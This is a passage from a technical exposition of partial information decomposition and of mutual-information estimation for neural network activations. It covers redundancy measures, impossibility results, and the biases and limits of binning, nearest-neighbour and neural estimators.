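With three units, redundancy and synergy can combine. Suppose Y and X₁ are independent fair bits, X₂ is X₁ XOR Y, and X₃ is a copy of Y. An observer can learn Y from unit 3 alone, or from units 1 and 2 together. Williams and Beer write the atom for this redundant information as {3}{12}, and here it contains the whole bit of information about Y.

Another atom, {12}{13}{23}, contains information that any two of the three units provide but no single unit does. For example, let Y and r be independent random numbers, each equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. Set

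X₁ = r, X₂ = r + Y, X₃ = r + 2Y,

and keep only the remainder after dividing by 3. Each unit alone is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 whatever Y is, but any two of them determine Y. Cryptographers use codes like this for secret sharing, which Gutknecht and colleagues mention as one application of PID.

#### How the number of atoms grows

The yes-or-no questions that gave four atoms for two units also work for more units. For every group of units, we ask whether the group carries a given piece of information. If the answer is yes for one group, it must also be yes for any larger group that contains it, because the larger group carries everything the smaller one does. Each set of answers that follows this rule defines one atom.

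According to *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025), there are 2ⁿ − 1 equations for n units, one for each group of units. The number of atoms is two less than the nth Dedekind number. The Dedekind numbers are a sequence from combinatorics that grows extremely fast.

| Units | Atoms | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
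| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 | 63 |

For eight units, there are more than 5 × 10²² atoms. Ehrlich and colleagues attribute this number to the many ways information can be distributed among several variables, not to a flaw in PID. But nobody can calculate a full decomposition for an ordinary layer, and they found it infeasible beyond five neurons. Researchers who study larger layers decompose pairs or other small subsets, merge neurons into groups, or calculate only a few atoms.

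#### The redundancy lattice

For three or more units, a redundancy measure has to give the amount of information that any collection of groups has in common, such as unit 3 and the pair of units 1 and 2. Williams and Beer arrange these collections in a *redundancy lattice*. At the bottom is the information common to all the individual units, and at the top is all the information the units carry together. One collection lies below another if any information common to the groups in the first must also be common to the groups in the second. For example, the collection {1}{3} lies below {3}{12} because any information that units 1 and 3 both carry is also carried by both unit 3 and the pair of units 1 and 2.

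At each position, the redundancy measure gives the sum of the atom there and all the atoms below it. One finds each atom by working up from the bottom and subtracting the atoms below it from this sum. For two units, this gives the redundancy R, then the unique parts I(X₁;Y) − R and I(X₂;Y) − R, and finally the synergy. In the three-unit example, unit 3 and the pair of units 1 and 2 have 1 bit in common. The atoms below {3}{12} are {1}{3}, {2}{3} and {1}{2}{3}, which are all zero because units 1 and 2 carry no information individually. The atom {3}{12} is therefore 1 bit.

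Simple differences of mutual informations become even less useful with more units. Williams and Beer consider the standard extension of the earlier difference, known as *interaction information*, to three units and a target. The measure gives 1 bit both when the units are independent fair bits and the target is their XOR, so the information is purely synergistic, and when all three units are copies of the target, so the information is purely redundant.

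#### How many neurons must an observer see?

Ehrlich and colleagues summarise each atom by its *degree of synergy*, the size of the smallest group of neurons from which an observer can get the information. It is 1 for {3}{12}, because unit 3 is enough, and 2 for {12}{13}{23}. Their *representational complexity* is the average degree of synergy over all the atoms, weighted by each atom's share of the total information. A value of 1 means that every piece of information is available from some single neuron, and a value equal to the number of neurons means that an observer learns nothing without seeing all of them.

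They also warn that studying only a sample of neurons can overstate synergy or miss it. If a researcher recorded only X₁ and X₂ in the example with {3}{12}, the bit would appear purely synergistic, even though the unrecorded neuron X₃ carries it alone. A sample of five neurons, meanwhile, can't reveal a code that needs six. Unique information also depends on the sample, because a neuron outside it may carry the same information.

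### Backup copies, dedicated units and joint codes

The atoms could help describe how parts of a network work together. Redundant information could come from backup copies, unique information from a unit dedicated to one job, and synergistic information from a joint code. The table shows what happens to each atom if an observer of two units loses access to X₁.

| Atom | Possible interpretation | After losing X₁ |
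|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Backup copies | Still available from X₂ |
| Unique to X₁ | X₁ is a dedicated unit | Lost |
| Unique to X₂ | X₂ is a dedicated unit | Still available from X₂ |
| Synergistic | Joint code | Lost |

The edges of a circuit diagram don't show these differences. Riedl and Rosas apply this vocabulary to attention heads, groups of AI agents, and teams of people and AI. They associate redundancy with robustness and synergy with efficient but fragile coding. The secret-sharing example is an exception, because its information is entirely synergistic but survives the loss of any one unit.

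Two units can carry redundant information about a target without either being a copy of the other. The AND gate, for example, has 0.311 redundant bits under MMI even though its inputs are independent coin flips. A researcher who finds redundancy should therefore also check whether the units share information with each other. The atoms describe what an observer could learn from the activations, and Van Santen and colleagues caution that a claim about mechanism, such as that two sources act jointly on the target, requires assumptions from outside the probability distribution.

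The resolution problem of mutual information also affects PID. If two neurons in a deterministic network each identify the input at full precision, each carries as much information about the label as the pair does, so by the PID equations all of that information is redundant, as with the copies. Ehrlich and colleagues' networks avoid this because each neuron's activation is quantised to four or eight levels.

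The atoms depend on the choice of axes, unlike the mutual information of a whole layer. In the earlier example of two neurons that each store an independent fair bit, suppose the target is the first bit. Before the rotation, the first neuron has 1 bit of unique information. After the rotation, MMI and Bertschinger and colleagues' measure both divide that bit into half a bit of redundancy, which either neuron provides alone, and half a bit of synergy, which requires both neurons.

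## Is there one correct decomposition?

The basic PID equations for two units leave one quantity undetermined, and researchers disagree about how to define it. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches since 2010 and find no consensus on the best one. Several theorems show that no measure can have all the properties researchers want, so a new formula can't end the disagreement. Whether two neurons count as redundant can therefore depend on which measure a researcher chose.

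### Four measures and the ideas behind them

Williams and Beer's I_min, used earlier for the cat and dog neurons, compares the units separately for each value of the target:

I_min = Σᵧ p(y) min[I(X₁;Y=y), I(X₂;Y=y)].

Here I(X₁;Y=y) is the average amount by which unit 1's activity reduces the surprise of the target value y. Minimum mutual information (MMI) compares the two units only once, taking the smaller of their overall mutual informations with Y.

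MMI always sets the unique information of at least one unit to zero. If unit 1 carries no more information than unit 2, then R = I(X₁;Y), and so

U₁ = I(X₁;Y) − R = 0

U₂ = I(X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y).

Suppose two neurons carry 0.30 and 0.31 bits about a target. MMI gives 0.30 bits of redundancy and 0.01 bits of unique information, whatever the neurons respond to. It therefore never assigns unique information to both neurons in a pair, even in a network built so that each has some.

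Bertschinger and colleagues based their measure on decisions in games where the reward depends on the player's action and the target's value. Unit 1 has unique information if, in at least one such game, a player who sees only unit 1 can expect a higher reward than a player who sees only unit 2. Because each player sees one unit, the expected rewards depend only on how each unit separately relates to the target. The formula for U₁ therefore takes a minimum over all joint distributions that preserve those two relations. Liardi and colleagues report the criticisms that the minimisation can introduce correlations between the units that aren't in the data, which inflates redundancy, and that the underlying assumption fails in a broader class of games. The measure also works for only two units.

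Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral proposed *shared exclusions* in 2021. Suppose that on a particular input, unit 1 has the value x₁ and unit 2 has the value x₂. One observer sees only unit 1 and another sees only unit 2. Both can be certain of the statement "X₁ = x₁ or X₂ = x₂", which excludes every case where both units have other values. Gutknecht (2026), in *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known*, gives the redundancy for this input as

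r = log₂ [p(y | X₁ = x₁ or X₂ = x₂) / p(y)],

where y is the actual value of the target. R is the average of r over all inputs. It can be negative, because a true statement can make the actual target value seem less likely.

### The copy example

The measures disagree most clearly when the target is a pair of independent bits and each unit encodes one of them. Suppose one neuron encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular, another encodes whether the sentence is in the past tense, and the target is the combination of the two. If the two properties are independent and each is equally likely to be true or false, the basic equations allow any redundancy from 0 to 1 bit, as in Griffith's example.

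I_min and MMI both give 1 bit of redundancy. Each neuron raises the probability of the correct combination from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1 bit. The smaller of the two gains is therefore 1 bit for every target value, so I_min is 1 bit. MMI is 1 bit because each neuron carries 1 bit overall. The equations then give no unique information and 1 bit of synergy.

Under Bertschinger and colleagues' definition, each neuron must still reveal its own part of the target, as in the dyadic system, so U₁ = 1 and R = 0. In terms of decisions, someone betting on whether the subject is singular always wins after seeing the first neuron, but wins only half the time after seeing the second.

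Under *shared exclusions*, if both bits are 0, the statement "X₁ = 0 or X₂ = 0" leaves three of the four combinations possible. The probability of the correct combination rises from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. The gain is the same for every input, so R = 0.415 bits.

The table compares the redundancy in this example with that in three earlier ones, in bits.

| Target | I_min | MMI | Bertschinger and colleagues | Shared exclusions |
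|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single bit that both units copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR of the units | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.585 |
| AND of the units | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.123 |
| Pair of bits, one from each unit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.415 |

In 2013 Harder, Salge and Polani proposed the *identity property* to rule out I_min's answer here. It requires the redundancy about the pair (X₁, X₂) to equal I(X₁;X₂). A weaker version, the *independent identity property*, requires only that this redundancy be zero when the two units are independent.

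There is also a case for some redundancy. We could relabel the four combinations A, B, C and D, which hides the target's two parts. If the first neuron rules out C and D and the second rules out B and D, both rule out D. Matthias and colleagues consider zero redundancy reasonable under some conceptions of redundancy but not a universal requirement. Zero is the more useful answer for someone looking for backup copies, since the neuron for tense can't replace the neuron for number.

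The same problem arises with measurements over time. Liardi and colleagues consider two time series that each predict their own future but are nearly unrelated to each other. If the target is their joint future, we expect mostly unique information. When the two series are independent, MMI instead gives redundancy and an equal amount of synergy. Riedl and Rosas describe tests for emergence, one of which checks for synergy about this kind of target. With MMI, two units that never interact could pass this test unless the researcher subtracts a suitable baseline.

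### Three bits of atoms in a two-bit target

In 2014 Rauh and colleagues showed that the identity property creates a problem for three units. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, let X₃ be their XOR, and let the target Y be all three bits.

1. Any two of the bits determine the third, so Y has four equally likely values. The units together carry 2 bits about Y, and each unit alone carries 1 bit.

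2. Y is a re-encoding of the pair (X₁, X₂), because X₃ adds nothing new. X₁ and X₂ are independent, so by the independent identity property, they have no redundant information about Y. The same is true of the other two pairs.

3. Units 2 and 3 together determine Y, so they carry everything that unit 1 carries. But neither of them alone shares any information with unit 1. Unit 1's bit must therefore be in the atom {1}{23}, which contains information available from unit 1 alone or from units 2 and 3 together.

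4. By the same reasoning, the atoms {2}{13} and {3}{12} contain 1 bit each.

5. These three atoms add up to 3 bits, but the total is only 2 bits.

The argument assumes that no atom is negative, because a negative atom elsewhere could bring the total back to 2 bits. Liardi and colleagues point out that a published proof of a similar contradiction also relies on this assumption, despite the claim that it doesn't.

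Matthias and colleagues proved that the independent identity property, non-negative atoms and re-encoding invariance can't all hold when there are three or more units, although any two of them can. *Re-encoding invariance* means that the atoms stay the same when we reversibly relabel the values of the units or the target. With only two units, Bertschinger and colleagues' measure has all three properties.

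### Conflicts with the chain rule

A researcher could avoid Rauh and colleagues' result by rejecting the identity property, which has no counterpart in ordinary information theory. Matthias and colleagues proved a more basic result that doesn't use it. Mutual information is non-negative, is unaffected by re-encoding, and obeys a chain rule, which says that the information about a pair of targets is the information about one plus the information about the other once the first is known. They showed that PID can't keep all three properties, even with only two units. For redundancy, the *target chain rule* is

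R(Y₁,Y₂) = R(Y₁) + R(Y₂|Y₁).

Their proof uses two independent fair bits, X₁ and X₂, as the units. The target is the pair (X₁, W), where W is the XOR of X₁ and X₂. We can apply the chain rule in either order.

- *X₁, then W.* Unit 2 has no information about X₁, so the units share none. Once we know X₁, unit 1 has nothing to add about W, so again they share none. The total redundancy is 0.

- *W, then X₁.* Neither unit alone has any information about W, so they share none. Once we know W, either unit determines X₁, so they share the whole bit. The total redundancy is 1 bit.

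Both calculations have the same target, with its two parts in a different order. Re-encoding invariance requires the answers to match, so the three properties cannot all hold, though any two of them can hold together, as with the earlier result.

Allowing negative atoms isn't enough to avoid this contradiction. The proof still works if redundancy is zero whenever one unit has no information about the target, and equals all the information in the target whenever each unit alone determines it. Shared exclusions obeys the target chain rule but violates the first condition, which is why its redundancy for the XOR pair is −0.585 bits rather than zero. A 2018 measure by Finn and Lizier also violates this condition. If the target is a copy of unit 1 and unit 2 is an unrelated coin, their measure gives 1 bit of redundancy. A neuron with no information about a concept could therefore count as redundant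 with the neuron that encodes it.

#### When one unit is already known

Gutknecht considers a chain rule for the units instead of the target. Suppose a researcher already knows the value of unit 3 and wants to decompose the information that units 1 and 2 add. One method is to decompose the information of all three units, discard the atoms that unit 3 provides, and regroup the rest by whether obtaining them now requires unit 1, unit 2 or both. Another is to fix the value of unit 3, decompose the information of units 1 and 2, and average the results over unit 3's values.

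Gutknecht proves that these methods agree exactly when redundancy obeys a *source chain rule*. For three units, the rule is

R(13,23;Y) = I(X₃;Y) + R(1,2;Y|X₃),

where the left-hand side is the information that units 1 and 3 together have in common with units 2 and 3 together. With three or more units, this rule is incompatible with non-negative atoms.

In the proof, C and Y are independent fair bits. Unit 1 is the OR of C and Y, unit 2 is their AND, and unit 3 is C. When C is 0, unit 1 copies Y and unit 2 is always 0. When C is 1, unit 2 copies Y and unit 1 is always 1. Once we know C, either unit 1 or unit 2 is constant, so a new decomposition gives no redundancy between them.

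Over all inputs, however, units 1 and 2 each carry 0.311 bits about Y and together carry 0.5 bits. If no atom is negative, they must have at least 0.123 bits of redundancy (0.311 + 0.311 − 0.5, calculated before rounding). Unit 3 has no information about Y, so the first method discards none of this redundancy. It therefore gives at least 0.123 bits of redundancy, while the second method gives none. With I_min, the difference is half a bit.

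If the units were two neurons, the switch C would determine which one carries the signal. A researcher who pooled all the inputs would find the neurons partly redundant, even though they never both carry the signal for the same value of C. The shared-exclusions measure obeys the source chain rule, but two of its atoms in this example are −0.25 bits each.

### Is the lattice itself at fault?

In *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) argue that changing the required properties won't solve the problem, because the redundancy lattice leaves out relations between atoms. Their proof compares two systems, each with three units of three bits. The nine bits form three groups, each with one bit from each unit, and each bit in a group is the XOR of the other two. The target consists of three bits, each from a different group and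 a different unit.

In both systems, an observer can get each target bit from one unit alone or from the other two together. Lyu and colleagues therefore assign 1 bit to each of the atoms {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12}, and 0 bits to the others. In one system the three target bits are independent, so the units carry 3 bits about the target. In the other, one target bit is the XOR of the other two, so the units carry only 2 bits. Since the atoms have the same values in both systems, no formula can calculate the total information from them.

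This result shows that the atoms can't always have their intended meaning, which is the amount of information that particular groups of units can recover. It doesn't rule out measures that obey the basic equations, but such a measure must give the two systems different atoms, because the atoms have to add up to 3 bits in one and 2 bits in the other.

### What would it mean to call two neurons redundant?

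**Accepting negative atoms.** With shared exclusions, redundancy measures how much two observers' shared knowledge helps them guess the target. In the XOR example, suppose both units are 0, so Y is also 0. The shared statement "X₁ = 0 or X₂ = 0" leaves three combinations, only one of which gives Y = 0. It therefore lowers the probability of the correct answer from 1/2 to 1/3, which makes the redundancy negative. Matthias and colleagues say that negative values can be reasonable if they have an interpretation, such as misinformation here, but that anyone proposing such a measure has to provide one.

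A positive value from shared exclusions wouldn't show that one neuron can replace the other, since the measure gives 0.415 bits in the copy example. A value near zero could result from helpful and misleading contributions cancelling out. Researchers can check for this by calculating the two contributions separately.

If we give up the identity property and use I_min or MMI, a claim of redundancy may mean only that two neurons provide similar amounts of information. Chicharro suggests giving up re-encoding invariance instead, so that a measure can take account of the target's separate parts. The redundancy of two neurons could then change if we described the target with one four-valued label rather than two yes-or-no properties. Matthias and colleagues consider re-encoding invariance the hardest property to give up. They point out that our uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature shouldn't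 depend on whether we measure it in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

For a claim about two neurons and one fixed target, the target chain rule is probably the easiest property to give up. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure doesn't obey it, but has a clear interpretation in terms of decisions. If neuron 1 has no unique information, then someone who sees neuron 2 instead can do at least as well in any decision task whose reward depends on the target. This is close to what people ordinarily mean by a backup copy, but it describes what an observer could do with the activations. The network itself may be unable to use neuron 2 in place of neuron 1.

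Lyu and colleagues add up atoms differently when the target consists of all three variables in the system. Under their rule, the atoms {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12} always have the same value, and the total includes only two of them. This gives the correct total of 2 bits in Rauh and colleagues' example. For larger systems, Lyu and colleagues suggest recording the relations between atoms explicitly, perhaps in a hypergraph, whose edges can join more than two items. They leave this to future work, so it doesn't yet give researchers a way to measure redundancy among many neurons.

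Kolchinsky (2022) defines synergy separately from redundancy and doesn't require the atoms to add up to the total information, so the redundancy of two neurons and the three mutual informations no longer determine the neurons' synergy. Matthias and colleagues object that the result isn't a decomposition of mutual information.

Riedl and Rosas recommend choosing a measure based on the problem and the data, since some measures work only for discrete variables and MMI is best justified for Gaussian ones. A claim that two neurons are redundant would then be incomplete without the name of the measure, and two studies using different measures could disagree without either being wrong.

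Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026), in *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*, object that this choice doesn't come from the structure of the system, and they define synergy geometrically instead. For two units, they construct one distribution in which only unit 1 informs us directly about the target and another in which only unit 2 does. They combine these two distributions by multiplying weighted powers of their probabilities, and define synergy as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual distribution and the closest such combination. In the copy example, one of these combinations matches the actual distribution exactly, so the synergy is zero, and the basic equations then make the redundancy zero too. This definition is well motivated, but it isn't the only possible one.

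Researchers can sometimes avoid choosing a measure by reporting the range of redundancy that the basic equations allow when no atom is negative. Suppose two neurons carry 0.6 and 0.5 bits about a target, and together carry 0.7 bits. Their redundancy must be between 0.4 and 0.5 bits, and their synergy between 0 and 0.1 bits. A researcher could safely report that the neurons are mostly redundant, but not that they have any synergy.

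MMI gives the upper end of both ranges, so finding synergy with it is weak evidence unless the range is narrow. Riedl and Rosas analyze people working with AI and use a case where the range is narrow. When a question is so hard that the person's answer gives almost no information about the joint outcome, the redundancy between person and AI must be close to zero. They say this holds for every valid measure, but it doesn't hold for measures with negative atoms, such as Finn and Lizier's.

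In the copy example, the range is too wide to show whether the neurons for number and tense are redundant.

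## How well can these quantities be estimated from real activations?

Researchers have to estimate all of these quantities from a finite sample of inputs, but a layer can take far more combinations of values than any sample contains. If we divide the activations of just twelve neurons into ten bins each, there are 10¹² possible combinations, and a sample of a million inputs can include at most one in a million of them.

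### Binning and nearest neighbours

The simplest estimator counts how often each cell occurs with each value of the target and treats these frequencies as the true probabilities. When there are few inputs per cell, its estimate of the information is too high. Suppose we label 1,000 inputs "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin, and the neurons' activations are also random, falling evenly and independently into ten bins. The estimate will be above zero even though the activations carry no information about the labels.

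| Neurons | Cells | Average estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 10¹² | 1.00 |

With twelve neurons, almost certainly no two inputs share a cell. Each occupied cell then contains a single label, so the activations appear to determine the labels completely. Using fewer bins reduces this error but ignores finer differences between activations.

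*Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a formula for the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy for any distribution. For one neuron with ten bins and a yes-or-no label, the formula requires about 1.2 million inputs to estimate the mutual information to within 0.1 bits with 95% confidence. This number grows at least in proportion to the number of combinations of bin and label. The formula covers the worst case, and the typical error can be much smaller, as the first row of the table shows.

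*Nearest-neighbour* estimators avoid fixed bins. They find the distance from each sample point to its kth nearest neighbour, for some small k. If this distance is short, the density of points there must be high. Averaging the negative logarithm of the density gives an entropy, and the mutual information is

I(X;Y) = h(X) + h(Y) − h(X,Y),

where h is the version of entropy for continuous variables.

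The method assumes that the density hardly changes between a point and its neighbours. This assumption fails when the neighbours are far away, as they are in high dimensions. Suppose 1,000 points are spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube that contains one point on average has sides of length 0.001 in one dimension, 0.56 in twelve dimensions and 0.99 in 500. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) reports that traditional estimators often fail beyond about ten dimensions, counting both variables together. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) finds that nearest-neighbour methods still do best when the dimension, the mutual information and the sample size are all small.

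### Neural estimators

Newer estimators train a neural network, called a *critic*, to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones. For example, a real pair might be a layer's activations on an input and that input's label, while a shuffled pair uses the label of a different input. If the critic can distinguish them, the variables share information.

MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses the inequality

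I(X;Y) ≥ E[f(X,Y)] − ln E[exp f(X,Y′)],

where f is the critic's score and Y′ comes from a randomly chosen other input. The result is in nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. The two sides are equal when the critic's score is the logarithm of how much more often a pair occurs together than it would by chance.

The second average is hard to estimate because rare pairs can dominate it. Suppose X has 2²⁰ equally likely values and Y is a copy of X, so they share 20 bits. The ideal critic gives matching values a score of ln 2²⁰ and all other pairs a very large negative score. A random pair matches once in 2²⁰ times and then contributes 2²⁰ to the average, so the true average is 1 and its logarithm is 0. But 1,000 random pairs have only a 0.1% chance of including a match. Without one, the sample average is close to zero, its logarithm is a large negative number, and the estimate is far too high.

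*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) points out that MINE's estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds on mutual information, even though the inequality MINE is based on is valid.

InfoNCE has a more stable estimate but a strict ceiling. Its critic gets a batch of K real pairs and has to identify which y belongs with each x. The estimate is the average over the batch of

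log₂ [exp f(xᵢ,yᵢ) / mᵢ], where mᵢ = (1/K) Σⱼ exp f(xᵢ,yⱼ).

The sum in mᵢ includes the correct pair, so mᵢ is at least 1/K times the numerator. The fraction therefore can't exceed K, and the estimate can't exceed log₂ K. With a batch of K = 1,024 samples, the maximum is 10 bits. If a layer distinguishes all of 4,096 equally likely inputs, its activations carry 12 bits of information about the input, but the InfoNCE estimate still can't exceed 10. This limit doesn't matter for a yes-or-no label, which has at most 1 bit of entropy.

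Poole and colleagues prove that InfoNCE gives a lower bound on average. They also construct estimators that fall between InfoNCE and a less biased but noisier method, with a ceiling of log(K/α) for α between 0 and 1. Lowering α raises the ceiling but makes the estimates more variable. When the distribution of one variable given the other is known, as it can be for a layer with added noise, they can calculate both a lower and an upper bound without training a critic.

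### A limit on guaranteed lower bounds

A better critic can't fully solve the problem. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018), the main theorem applies to every method that turns N samples into a lower bound on mutual information. Suppose that, for any distribution whatsoever, the method's answer is at most the true value with a probability of at least 99%. Then for any distribution and any N of at least 50, the answer is at most

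2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96%. For a million samples, this limit is about 47 bits. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take roughly 90 trillion samples.

The proof relies on distributions that can't be told apart from a sample. If 1,000 samples of X all have different values, X might have 100 million equally likely values and an entropy of 27 bits, or 10¹⁰⁰ equally likely values and an entropy of 332 bits. Repeats would be very unlikely in either case, so a method that reliably avoids overestimating the first entropy can't report much more than 27 bits for the second. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so the same limit applies to it. McAllester and Stratos make this precise by replacing the rare values of any distribution with about N² equally likely ones, where N is the sample size. They also found an error in a published proof that MINE needs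 far fewer samples.

The theorem is a serious obstacle to certifying how much information a wide layer carries about its whole input. Information about a label with a few possible values is far below the limit, so the theorem doesn't prevent measuring it. It also doesn't rule out accurate estimates that come without a guarantee, or guarantees that depend on assumptions about the distribution.

McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator without a guarantee, the *difference of entropies*. They train one model to predict X alone and another to predict X from Y, then subtract the second model's log loss from the first's. Each loss is an upper bound on an entropy, but their difference can be too high or too low.

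They compared the estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables with known mutual information. Each estimator trained for 3,000 steps, with 128 new samples per step. The table shows some of their results, converted to bits.

| True value | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 13.5 | 7.0 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 49.9 | 7.0 | 150.3 |

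InfoNCE reached 7 bits, the most it can estimate with batches of 128. The test favoured the difference of entropies because that estimator's models here were Gaussian, like the data, although a version that wrongly assumed a logistic distribution did about as well. Every estimator's settings were also tuned to bring its result as close as possible to the true value, which can't be done with real activations, where that value is unknown.

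### Sample guarantees for V-information

V-information is easier to estimate because it depends on the log loss of readers, and a reader's log loss is just an average over inputs. If a reader's loss is always between 0 and F bits, McAllester and Stratos's formula implies that its average on N new inputs differs from its expected loss by at most

F √[ln(2/δ) / 2N]

with probability 1 − δ. For example, a reader that never gives the correct value a probability below 1/1,024 has a maximum loss of 10 bits. With 10,000 test inputs, its measured loss is within 0.14 bits of the expected loss with 95% confidence. The number of neurons doesn't appear in the formula.

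This guarantee covers one reader, chosen before testing. V-information depends on the best reader in V, and searching through many readers makes it more likely that one will do well by luck. We can cover every reader in a finite family at once by replacing 2/δ with 2|V|/δ, where |V| is the number of readers. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ linear readers with 4,096 weights of 16 bits each, so extending the same guarantee to all of them takes about 12,000 times as many inputs. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for infinite families, replacing the number of readers with a measure of how well the family can fit random data.

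The estimate becomes less certain as V grows and V-information approaches mutual information. But to show only that a layer has at least a certain amount of usable information, a researcher can train a single reader, test it on new inputs and use the first formula.

### High-dimensional data with simple structure

Mutual information is also easier to estimate when high-dimensional variables are related in a simple way. Abdelaleem and colleagues generated pairs of 10-dimensional variables with 4 bits of mutual information, then used fixed random neural networks to map each variable to 500 dimensions. InfoNCE estimated the 4 bits accurately from only 256 pairs because its critic first compressed each variable to a few dimensions.

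With the same 4 bits spread over 100 underlying dimensions, the estimators recovered only part of the information, even with about 100,000 pairs. With 500 underlying dimensions, the estimates were far too low because each dimension carried only about 0.008 bits, too little to distinguish from chance.

When the true mutual information was 8 bits, InfoNCE reached its maximum of 7 bits, and SMILE, a version of MINE that limits the critic's scores, greatly overestimated it on large samples. Adding noise to SMILE's compressed variables and penalizing the use of too many bits made SMILE accurate with a few hundred pairs.

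Results on images were mixed. Abdelaleem and colleagues paired distorted images from the same handwritten digit class, so the two images in each pair shared log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. From 16,384 pairs, they estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. For small colour photographs, estimates from a network trained from scratch were still rising at about 100,000 pairs, but estimates from the activations of a pretrained image classifier levelled off with far fewer.

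That last result is encouraging for interpretability, since it suggests that a trained layer can make information about a class easier to estimate. A layer's information about its whole input looks harder to estimate. If a language model's layer represents thousands of independent features, this information is spread over thousands of dimensions, as in the experiments that failed.

#### Compressing the activations first

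In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder to summarise the activations in a few numbers, then applied a conventional estimator to the summary. They tested this method on a convolutional digit classifier with added noise and found that training may have several phases of fitting and compression, whereas Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had described one of each.

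They also prove that compression can lose all the relevant information. Suppose one neuron varies widely but has nothing to do with the label, while another varies only slightly but determines the label. If an autoencoder has to summarise the two neurons in one number, it can reduce its reconstruction error most by keeping the first, which leaves no information about the label in the summary.

#### Assuming independent neurons

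*Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) develops an estimator for recordings of 100 to 10,000 biological neurons. It assumes that the neurons vary independently once the stimulus is fixed. This would be a poor assumption for artificial neurons when the target is a label, since many different inputs share a label and the neurons' activations may vary together across those inputs. In the XOR example, each unit determines the other once we know Y. An estimator that treated them as independent given Y would report 0 bits of information about Y instead of 1.

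#### Flows and diffusion models

Several recent estimators adapt the methods behind image generators. *FMMI* (2025) trains a network to move shuffled pairs gradually until they have the same distribution as real pairs. Real pairs have less entropy than shuffled ones, and the difference is the mutual information, which the estimator calculates from how much the movement contracts the space around each point. A second version moves only one of the variables, which can be more efficient in high dimensions.

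*InfoBridge* (2025) uses a related technique based on diffusion models. It reports results comparable to other methods in low dimensions and better results for images, protein data and large amounts of information.

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* agrees that generative estimators have an advantage when the dimension and the information are both high, but notes that they need complex models even for simple relationships. It finds no estimator that is best overall. The number of samples that critic-based methods need grows exponentially with the true information, and many neural estimators do well only if the researcher compresses the data first. Abdelaleem and colleagues are more sceptical of the generative methods, which failed or were unreliable in their tests when samples did not outnumber dimensions, without any indication that they had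 failed.

### Estimating redundancy and synergy

Partial information decomposition combines several estimates of mutual information, so errors in those estimates can look like interactions. In the earlier example of random neurons and 1,000 inputs, the binned estimates are about 0.01 bits for each neuron and 0.08 bits for each pair. With MMI as the redundancy measure, the difference of about 0.07 bits counts as synergy, even though the neurons are unrelated to the labels. Sampling error tends to create spurious synergy like this because the pair's estimate uses the most cells and is therefore usually the most inflated.

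#### Gaussian estimators

One way to avoid counting cells is to assume that the units and the target have a joint Gaussian distribution. For a single-number target, a linear regression is then enough. If the units together explain a fraction R² of the target's variance,

I = −½ log₂(1 − R²).

A researcher fits one regression for each unit and one for the pair, then uses MMI to compute the atoms from these fits. Pairs need few samples, but the bias returns for large groups. With 1,000 inputs, a regression on 500 unrelated neurons explains about half of the target's variance by chance, which gives 0.5 bits of spurious information.

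More seriously, a regression can detect only some kinds of synergy. If one neuron holds the target plus noise and another holds only the same noise, subtracting the second from the first recovers the target, and the Gaussian method correctly finds synergy. But no weighted sum of the two coins in the XOR example predicts Y, so the method estimates zero synergy for the standard example of pure synergy.

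#### Neural estimators

Bertschinger and colleagues' measure is harder to estimate because it requires a search over all joint distributions that preserve each unit's relation to the target. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) uses BATCH, a method Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023. BATCH trains a neural network to represent the optimal distribution, repeatedly rescaling the network's output to keep it consistent with both units' relations to the target.

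BATCH works with two sources, which can be long lists of numbers, and a target, which must have a finite number of possible values. Xiu and colleagues therefore studied multiple-choice questions about images, with the image and the text as the sources and the model's answer as the target. To find what the model would answer from one source alone, they replaced the other source's internal representation with random noise of a similar scale. They trained the estimator on 1,500 to 3,246 examples per dataset and calculated the atoms on another 500 to 1,083.

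Unique information is the minimum over the allowed distributions, so a search that misses the minimum overestimates unique information and underestimates redundancy and synergy. This assumes that the other parts of the estimate are exact, but in practice they add their own errors. Xiu and colleagues also had to choose how to summarise each source and when to treat the model's answer as a guess, and they tested alternatives for both.

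### Substitutes for a full decomposition

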